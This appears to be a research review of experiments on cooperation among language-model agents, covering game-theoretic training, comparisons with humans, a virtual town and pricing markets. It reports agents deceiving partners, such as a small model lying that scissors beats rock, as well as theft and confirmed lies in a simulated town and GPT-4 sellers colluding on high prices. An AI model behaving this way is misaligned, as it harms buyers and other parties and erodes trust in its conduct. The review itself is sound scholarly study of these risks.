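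Extending the record from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the text-prediction models, 8 points in the models that had learned from examples and 11 points in the final models. Most of the difference between stages therefore arose before any training on rewards. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with the longer record, the text-prediction models cooperated in 54% of decisions when cooperation was most worthwhile, compared with 16% for the models that had learned from examples and 12% for the final models.

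The early models may not have been more cooperative in any useful sense. In that game, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time across all four payoff settings, about as often as an agent choosing at random between two options would. Later training seems to have made the models more sensitive to payoffs. In the public goods game, their cooperation fell by about 10 points as contributing became less worthwhile, compared with 3 points for the text-prediction models. Li and Shirado suggested that training on human feedback makes a model's quick answers generous, but these small models showed no sign of that in long games.

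### Training on an agent's own payoff

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train open models from several developers. Each model played against itself, and each agent was rewarded for its own payoff. Every model ended up playing selfishly in all three games, even those that had started out more cooperative.

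One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires agents to talk. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, and they average 27.5 points. If they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all, they average 50 points. Over many rounds, each player gets the winning hand equally often. The trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins.

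To restore cooperation, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced for small neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts the probability of an action by its advantage *A*, meaning how much better than expected it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

*A* + *m* · *H* · *B*

Here *B* is the action's advantage for the partner, *H* is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, weighted toward recent rounds, and *m* is a constant. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, defecting has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −2 for its partner, and *m* is 1.

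- If earlier rounds went well and *H* is 2, cooperating scores −1 + 4 = 3 and defecting scores −3, so training makes cooperation more likely.
- If earlier rounds went badly and *H* is −2, cooperating scores −5 and defecting scores 5, so training makes defection more likely.

The result resembles tit-for-tat, although the reward did not include that rule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned 2.96 points a round with each other, close to the 3 points of full cooperation. Without the extra term, they earned 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

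Piche and colleagues also had agents practise against earlier versions of themselves. Without this practice, agents in a game about splitting items went back to selfish play. Training requires the partner's rewards, but the finished agent can play without them.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), a model first learns to predict how repeated prisoner's dilemmas continue, beginning with 200,000 games between random players. It then chooses its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds, so it can take into account how its partner will respond.

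### Moral rewards

Another option is to reward an agent for behaving morally. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The partner played tit-for-tat, and the agent saw only the previous round. The researchers compared three main rewards.

- The selfish reward was the agent's own points. The agent learned to defect.
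- The duty-based reward took away 3 points whenever the agent defected against a partner that had just cooperated. The agent learned almost never to do so.
- The utilitarian reward was the two players' total points. The agent learned to cooperate.

The first result, defection against tit-for-tat, looks like a mistake, since steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1. The training seems to have credited each move only with its immediate payoff, without accounting for the partner's response. Switching to a moral reward halfway through training largely undid the selfish behavior.

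The agents' habits carried over to four other games with new labels for the actions. But the agents' behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels. They had partly learned what the words meant in training, and they often made similar choices in unrelated prompts that used the same words without any payoffs.

Other methods train on examples or on reasoning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o learned from choices calculated from economic theory for a selfish or a morally motivated player. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the agent's written moral reasoning, and this score replaced the reward for moral actions. The paper notes that nobody had checked these scores against human moral judgements.

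### Resistance to exploitation

An agent rewarded for the total of both players' points learns to be exploitable. In Tennant and colleagues' game, cooperating raises that total by 2 points whatever the partner does, so the reward favours cooperating even with a partner that always defects. At test time, this utilitarian agent cooperated almost regardless of what its partner had done. The duty-based agent, which had a rule against betraying cooperators, mostly defected after a defection and so could still defend itself.

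Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split show the same difference, in points per round.

| How the agent was trained | With a copy of itself | Against a selfishly trained agent | What the selfish agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the total of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the total payoff did best with one another and worst against a selfish partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against selfish partners, and they took some advantage of partners that always cooperated.

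A harder test is to pair an agent with an opponent that learns to exploit it. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason briefly. The small model learned to lie about the rules, telling its partner that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and earned less and less. The small model also learned to exploit GPT-5 Nano, in a single run. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it found no such way to exploit its partner and ended up cooperating.

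This protection is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in selfish play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed and produced garbled text. They also tested only two-player games, in which an agent can retaliate against a cheat without hurting anyone else.

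## Comparison with people and transfer beyond the game

Some researchers want agents to stand in for people in experiments that would be slow or expensive to run with human players. Others want to use the games to predict how agents will behave when they do real work together. Researchers cannot validate either use from the games alone.

Language-model agents are imperfect stand-ins for people, playing further from the game-theoretic equilibrium than people do in some games and closer to it in others. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models directly with people in strategic games, and each reports at least one measurable gap. GPT-3.5, for example, cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where the equilibrium is to defect, while people cooperated in 37%. But in the beauty contest, where players try to guess a fraction of the group's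 average guess, models played closer to the equilibrium than people did.

Agents can also respond to a change in the opposite way from people. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while most of the open models cooperated about equally with both or more with changing partners. Giving the models more history, a different story or different opponents did not make them consistently human-like.

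### The same network with people and with agents

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. It reran, with LLM agents, a large human experiment in which players on a network played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player chose one action for all its neighbours. It earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected on a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Theorists had expected the uneven network to help cooperators, but people cooperated at about the same rate on both.

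Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues kept the networks and payoffs and put a language model at every node. The prompt listed the neighbours' last choices and earnings and called the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. Cooperation on the lattice varied widely among nine open models. A Llama 4 model came closest to the human average, so the team used it for the remaining tests.

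Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. The agents also cooperated at similar rates on the two networks. The match in averages on the lattice is weak evidence, though, because the team had chosen the model for that match. The table gives the average cooperation rate and, in brackets, the standard deviation across individuals, both in percent. In the last two rows, the players' neighbours changed every round.

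| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

People differed from one another far more than the agents did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where people and agents varied by nearly the same amount. This may be because agents with 2 neighbours receive very different prompts from agents with 16, so their positions lead them to behave differently even though their dispositions are the same. On the lattice, every agent is in the same position, and the agents vary less.

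To see how demanding this test was, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced every player's decisions with random choices, setting the probability of cooperation to the average human rate. On two of the four networks, these random choices matched the distribution of individual human behaviour better than the Llama 4 agents did. The random choices had the advantage of being based on the human average, but they involved no strategy.

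The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. In the human experiment, a player's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line was different for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the agents' chance of cooperating after a cooperative move differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. After a defection it differed by 22 points, and the slope had the opposite sign. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the fluctuations in cooperation on the fixed networks closer to those in the human experiment, but the decision rules still did not match.

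### How an average can match when individuals do not

A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *a* + *bf*, where *f* is the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the last round. The number *a* is the agent's baseline, and *b* measures how strongly it responds to others. If everyone follows the rule and the neighbours are a fair sample of the population, the cooperation rate settles at the value *x* for which *x* = *a* + *bx*, which gives

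*x* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

Agents with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, which ignore their neighbours, cooperate 30% of the time, as do agents with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.5, which respond strongly to theirs. A population in which 30% of the members always cooperate and the rest never do has the same average but a much larger spread.

The populations behave differently when something changes. If a fifth of the members start cooperating in every round, agents that ignore their neighbours stay at 30%, while the rate among the responsive agents solves *x* = 0.15 + 0.5(0.2 + 0.8*x*) and so rises to about 42%. An experimenter who had checked only the original average could not have predicted which would happen. This matters when using agents to test a policy, because a policy is a change of this kind.

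The rule also helps explain a puzzling result in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Po Han Teo. "Level-k" refers to a theory that ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Teo compared Qwen 2.5 models with 96 people from St. Gallen in a four-player public goods game of ten rounds. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, out of 20. The models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

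When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give if the others gave a certain average, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the usual 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The model's stated rule was therefore similar to people's, but its contributions did not decline over the game as people's do. Teo takes this as a sign that the model does not revise its play as the game goes on.

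Flat contributions alone do not prove this, because an agent with a human-like *b* and a high enough *a* would also contribute a steady amount while responding to others in every round. The last round provides stronger support. The largest model nearly always kept contributing in that round, even though the prompt included advance notice that it would be the last.

Teo also tried to match the variety of human answers by raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random. This widened the spread around one typical answer, whereas human players' answers cluster around several. Pooling agents with different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread in the beauty contest from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

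### Contributions that ignore the stakes

A fixed habit is easiest to detect in a game where the best action changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys it all with probability *p*.

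If everyone pays an equal share of the target, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), so paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is 0, contributing protects nothing, so even a very generous or very cautious player has no reason to do it.

Huynh and colleagues ran copies of five commercial models at eleven levels of risk, with ten games at each. Four of the models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. People behaved differently in the original experiment, where half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. The table gives the average contribution at zero risk, the share of all games that reached the target, and how far earnings fell short of the best possible. The last column gives the contribution at zero risk when the prompt added that only the player's own final cash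 mattered.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Reached target | Payoff lost | Paid at zero risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% | 36.7 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok wasted most of its money by paying into a pool that was already full, which success rates alone would not show. Qwen's groups paid too little. Their players typically paid 2 units each for nine rounds, which brought the pool to about 108, and then almost all of them paid nothing in the tenth.

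Paying at low risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who fears losing everything might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. That fear doesn't justify paying at zero risk, as four of the five models did. Telling the models to care only about their own cash mostly stopped these payments, but Claude and Gemini still paid 20 units at a 10% risk. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

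Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying or keeping would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Similarly, Llama 3 70B could calculate the sustainable catch in GovSim but did not use it when fishing.

The models did adapt to their partners. With scripted partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4 units, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. The level of risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half. Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped contributing once the pool was full or could no longer be filled, while Qwen and Grok often continued. The paper's title is therefore a little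 too strong, because most of these agents responded reasonably well to the other players' moves and mainly failed to respond to the level of risk.

Strategies that work among copies of one model can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always contributed exactly the target amount, which left no margin for error. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 games succeeded, mostly because Qwen skipped its last contribution of 2 units. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which tend to contribute more than they need to, could still reach the target with a Qwen agent among them.

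### Planted cooperators

If agents respond to those around them, a few reliable cooperators might make a whole group more cooperative. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* and tried to infer from the results why agents cooperate. Ten players started with 10 tokens each. In each of ten rounds, they decided what share of their wealth to put into a pool, which was tripled and split equally. In some groups, one or two of the ten were programs that always gave everything. The other players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

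Without planted cooperators, contributions started at around 55% and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One planted cooperator roughly cancelled the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Showing everyone's individual contributions, instead of only the group average, helped about as much as one planted cooperator.

To look for motives, Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution before choosing its own. They then split each contribution into three parts that add up exactly:

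contribution = others' actual average + error in the prediction + contribution minus prediction.

In groups with two planted cooperators, agents underestimated the others' contributions by 5.0 points more than in groups with none, and gave 4.1 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as pessimism combined with free-riding, which the rise in total contributions hid.

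Arithmetic alone would produce most of that result. Suppose the model-driven agents give a share *c* on average. Each of them faces nine others, two of whom give everything, so the others' average is (7*c* + 2)/9. This exceeds *c* by 2(1 − *c*)/9, or 10 points when *c* is 55%. The two reported effects add up to 9.1 points. Agents that kept the same attitude and gave what the other model-driven agents gave would have looked about equally pessimistic and selfish. The experiment shows how the shortfall divides between predictions and choices, but it is poor evidence that planted cooperators made the agents greedier.

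Hu and colleagues then tested whether cooperation would continue after agents left their group. They told each agent that it would play once with nine strangers, and kept only a short summary of its beliefs. Agents that had spent ten rounds with planted cooperators gave no more than the others, except for GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two planted cooperators and had seen everyone's contributions. Those agents gave about 2 tokens more than the other results would predict. Contributions depended much more on the model. Gemini stayed generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

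They conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. The behaviour also fits ordinary conditional cooperation, since an agent that gives when others give has no reason to expect anything from strangers. The experiment did not change the models' parameters, so a norm could have persisted only in the text that the program carried over. The study has no human comparison group, and people who cooperate with their neighbours do not always cooperate with strangers.

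The agents' written reasons add little. Words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters when two planted cooperators were present, and words about cooperation stayed at 1.75. Hu and colleagues interpret the drop in risk words as a sign that the agents had left concern about risk to the cooperators, but a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence for that.

### Threats to validity

One of several problems with nearly all of these experiments is that the models have read about the games. Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with colours may help, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not report whether their agents still recognised the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash named it in *CoopEval* despite neutral labels. Huynh and colleagues called their game a collective-risk social dilemma in their main prompt. Most models still contributed at zero risk in a version without the name and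 the moral wording, so recognising the label probably wasn't why they contributed.

Results can also depend on small changes in the prompt, as they did in the one-shot games. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups, which had almost always failed, reached the target. In one rewording that kept all the rules, Grok's contribution fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units. The other three models hardly changed, so claims about a model's character are more reliable for some models than for others.

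A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. It might cooperate to look good, or it might treat the game as an exam question and give the textbook answer, so it is unclear whether suspicion raises or lowers cooperation. Cobben and colleagues could detect only suspicions that the models wrote down, and most of the experiments here recorded no check.

Finally, many designs have few runs per condition. If something happens in three runs out of three, its true frequency could still be as low as 37%, because at that frequency three out of three would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³). Ten out of ten raises that lower limit to 74%. Hu and colleagues ran each condition three times at a temperature of zero, which makes the answers nearly repeatable, so their runs may be closer to copies than to independent trials. Huynh and colleagues ran each condition ten times.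 Repeating the same prompt doesn't test sensitivity to wording, which requires more prompts.

### From games to teamwork

These problems would matter little to a developer if game scores predicted how well agents work together. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this most directly in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open models play six games and then work on scientific data.

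Each project had four teams of two or three agents, which worked one after another and passed on their results. They analysed invented data sets, for example on animal populations or patients' responses to a treatment, and wrote a report. The four teams shared a computing budget of between 50 cents and $10. Because the researchers had built the data, they knew the right findings. GPT-5.4 mini scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

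The table shows how the scores changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation above average, after controlling for model size and scores on general ability tests. In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. In team production, agents draw on a shared pool to improve their own work, and one poor piece of work can ruin the group's output.

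| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More drawn from the pool, team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
| The same, when members can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to the group, public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
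| More given, collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the games measure a cooperative disposition that predicts teamwork. But only team production has the same sign in all three columns, and a higher figure on that measure can mean either more cooperation or less. Under their default settings, the project succeeds only if everyone draws at least 6 of a possible 10 units, so an agent that draws 3 lets the team down and one that draws 10 wastes some of the pool.

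Several other results are the opposite of what would be expected. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with much higher quality, but taking more in a nearly identical version with fines was associated with much lower quality. A regression tends to produce large effects of opposite sign when two of its inputs are closely related, and a model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other.

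The intervals around these estimates are also likely to be too narrow. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and condition, but each model has only one score per game, so there are effectively 41 cases, with eleven measures of each model to explain them. The equation for the reports does not account for other differences between models. Kumar and colleagues call the result a predictive association and do not claim that cooperation caused better reports.

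Another reason not to expect a close link is that all the agents in a project ran on the same model, worked towards one report, and had no private payoff to protect. Such a team can fail through poor coordination or overspending, but its agents have little opportunity to act selfishly.

The method is attractive because it is quick to run. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project, and about 20 rounds give a stable score. Across twelve model families, models trained to reason at length were no further from the best group outcome in the games than the others. This makes it less likely that reasoning itself explains the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found.

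### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates in a game its designers know may have learned only that game. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested agents on situations and partners that their designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results.

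Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the steps it went through before acting. The agents played out stories in text, in which workers decided whether to join a strike, merchants haggled over fruit, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, friends chose a pub, and contestants on a reality show played social dilemmas. In some runs, copies of the agent formed the majority, which tests whether cooperation can survive a few outsiders. In others, the agent was the only visitor in a group, which tests whether it can pick up the group's habits.

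The organisers scaled scores from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest. The average agent scored 0.43, and only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent that the organisers had labelled rational. Agents lost 10 to 20 percentage points in situations that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

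Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice situations than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the practice set. Studies that report cooperation only in the game for which the prompt was written may have the same problem. The low average is weaker evidence about agents in general, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The 14 test situations were variations on the same five stories, so entirely new settings might have been even harder.

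### Fifteen days in a virtual town

Games and contests last minutes or hours, while companies may leave agents running for weeks. Emergence AI, a company that builds software for running groups of agents, tried to study them over a longer period in a simulated town. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They have over 120 tools for moving, talking, writing and voting. They need energy to survive, and they can pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have working tools for the first three.

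Emergence AI ran five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts in the table come from the company's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The researchers counted only lies they could confirm against the town's records, most often an agent begging for credits while claiming to have none.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
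|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 |

The GPT-5-mini agents broke few laws, but they died within a week because they did not do what they needed to survive. The Claude town was peaceful but had the most confirmed lies, so a low crime rate does not imply honesty.

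The finding that drew the most attention concerns the mixed town. The announcement reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models, and it concludes that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. But according to the paper, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed only 3 crimes in 8,168 actions (0.04%), all by the same agent. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes.

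Other changes in the paper are larger and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived with copies of themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents lied 18 times in their own town but told none of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town. If neighbours change how an agent behaves, they seem to have made Grok more peaceful and Claude more honest, and to have improved behaviour at least as much as they worsened it.

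Even that is uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town "several times" without giving the number, and they report only one run of each that they considered representative. They say the general character of each town was the same across runs, but they publish logs only for the runs they chose. The announcement reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the figures in the paper's table add up to 237, and neither document explains the difference. The researchers make no statistical claims and present the towns as illustrations of what the platform can show.

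One run per town also cannot show why an agent steals. A Claude agent that steals may be copying its neighbours, or it may be short of credits in a town where others steal from it and seven of the ten residents die. Separating these causes would require repeated runs that vary the neighbours' crimes while keeping the supply of credits the same.

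## When cooperation between agents harms others

Nearly every score in the experiments so far counts only the players' own points, so players can get a perfect score while harming people outside the game. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two guilty suspects who both stay silent get light sentences, which may be a bad result for the people they robbed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

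Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one copy on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Newer models also miscoordinate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents were told to help and lost nothing by helping, but OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

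In a conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and an emptied lake in GovSim are both conflicts in this sense.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually secret and harmful to others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as agents become more capable, because in both cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

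### What sellers' cooperation does to buyers

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $1 a unit, and each shop can charge $3 or $4. Ten people each want one. Eight would pay up to $5, and two would pay up to $3.50. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split equally between the two if the prices match. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone together |
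|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 and $4 | $12 | $12 | $8 | $32 |
| $3 and $4 | $20 | $0 | $17 | $37 |
| $3 and $3 | $10 | $10 | $17 | $37 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 12, 10 and 0, and charging $4 is the cooperative move. If both charge $4, their cooperation rate is 100% and their welfare on the *CoopEval* scale is 1. But the higher price earns the shops only $4 more in total and leaves the buyers $9 worse off. The other $5 is lost because two people no longer buy anything.

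The same things that help agents cooperate in other dilemmas help these shops keep prices high. By the grim-trigger formula, they can keep the price at $4 if the chance of another round is at least (20 − 12)/(20 − 10), or 80%. A signed contract that fines any shop that charges $3 would be an ordinary cartel agreement.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would reach high prices on their own. Over 300 periods, two agents sold similar but not identical products, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rival lost only some of its customers. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of the one-shot game, was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

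In every period, the program showed each agent both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits and the notes it had written. The prompt did not include the formula for demand or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents could not talk, so they could influence each other only through prices.

Fish and colleagues told every seller agent to put long-run profit first, then added either a warning against actions that undermine profitability or a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4 and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. With the reminder, the average price was 1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the warning, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the maximum. Neither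 version mentioned collusion or told the agents to avoid a price war.

In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, using the warning about profitability, and found that the tendency had persisted through two years of model development. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, and profits were about 43% of the way to the monopoly profit.

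To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' notes, some of which recommended avoiding price wars. They then went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of this kind, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. This is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that the text changed the prices. But the swap also erased the agent's other notes, which could account for some of the effect.

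The agents also punished price cuts, though mildly. With the warning about profitability, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the period before, and it carried about half of its own last price change into the next period. At these rates, a lasting cut of 1.00 by the rival would eventually lower the agent's price by about 0.20. With the other version, the immediate response was only 0.02. Punishment this weak might not stop a well-informed seller from undercutting, so the agents' caution probably matters more than the punishment they would have faced.

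A shop owner could start this collusion in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

These markets are simple, with two sellers and constant demand, but some evidence comes from a real market. German petrol stations began using price-setting software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. That software was not a language model, and the link to collusion is inferred from margins.

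### When high prices break down

Real sellers differ in their software, data and plans. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that several of these differences weaken collusion. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt made each one patient or short-sighted by setting how far ahead it should maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
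|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

The theory of repeated games explains much of this. A short-sighted seller has more to gain from undercutting, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to retaliate. Patient agents also kept prices near the competitive level when they faced Q-learning, an older kind of learning program. Buyers did not benefit when the sellers were models of different sizes, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The 36% with three sellers is harder to explain, since a third seller gives each of the others more customers to win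 by undercutting.

Fish and colleagues had also tried to make their agents less patient by telling them that profit now is better than profit later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. A general preference for early profit may be too vague to change what a model does, whereas a short horizon changes the task.

The way a seller connects the model to its shop also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a more competitive market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. In one set-up, the model chose a price every period after reading the full record, including the rival's prices, and two such agents kept prices high. In another, the model was called once every 25 periods, read a summary, and wrote down the probability of charging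 each possible price. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the set-ups, some pairs fell into a cycle in which one agent held a high price and the other sold just below it, with both prices above cost.

The set-ups differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the result. Sellers still have a reason to adopt language models with either set-up, because both kinds of agent earned more than most older pricing programs while those programs were still learning.

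Sellers may also tune their agents for profit. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), refining the agents' instructions made their collusion more stable, and the effect carried over to markets with different demand. Agents also collude in ways other than setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages. The paper also describes work by Affonso on shopping assistants, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in the assistant, which harms the shopper.

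### Agents that gave up their own tasks

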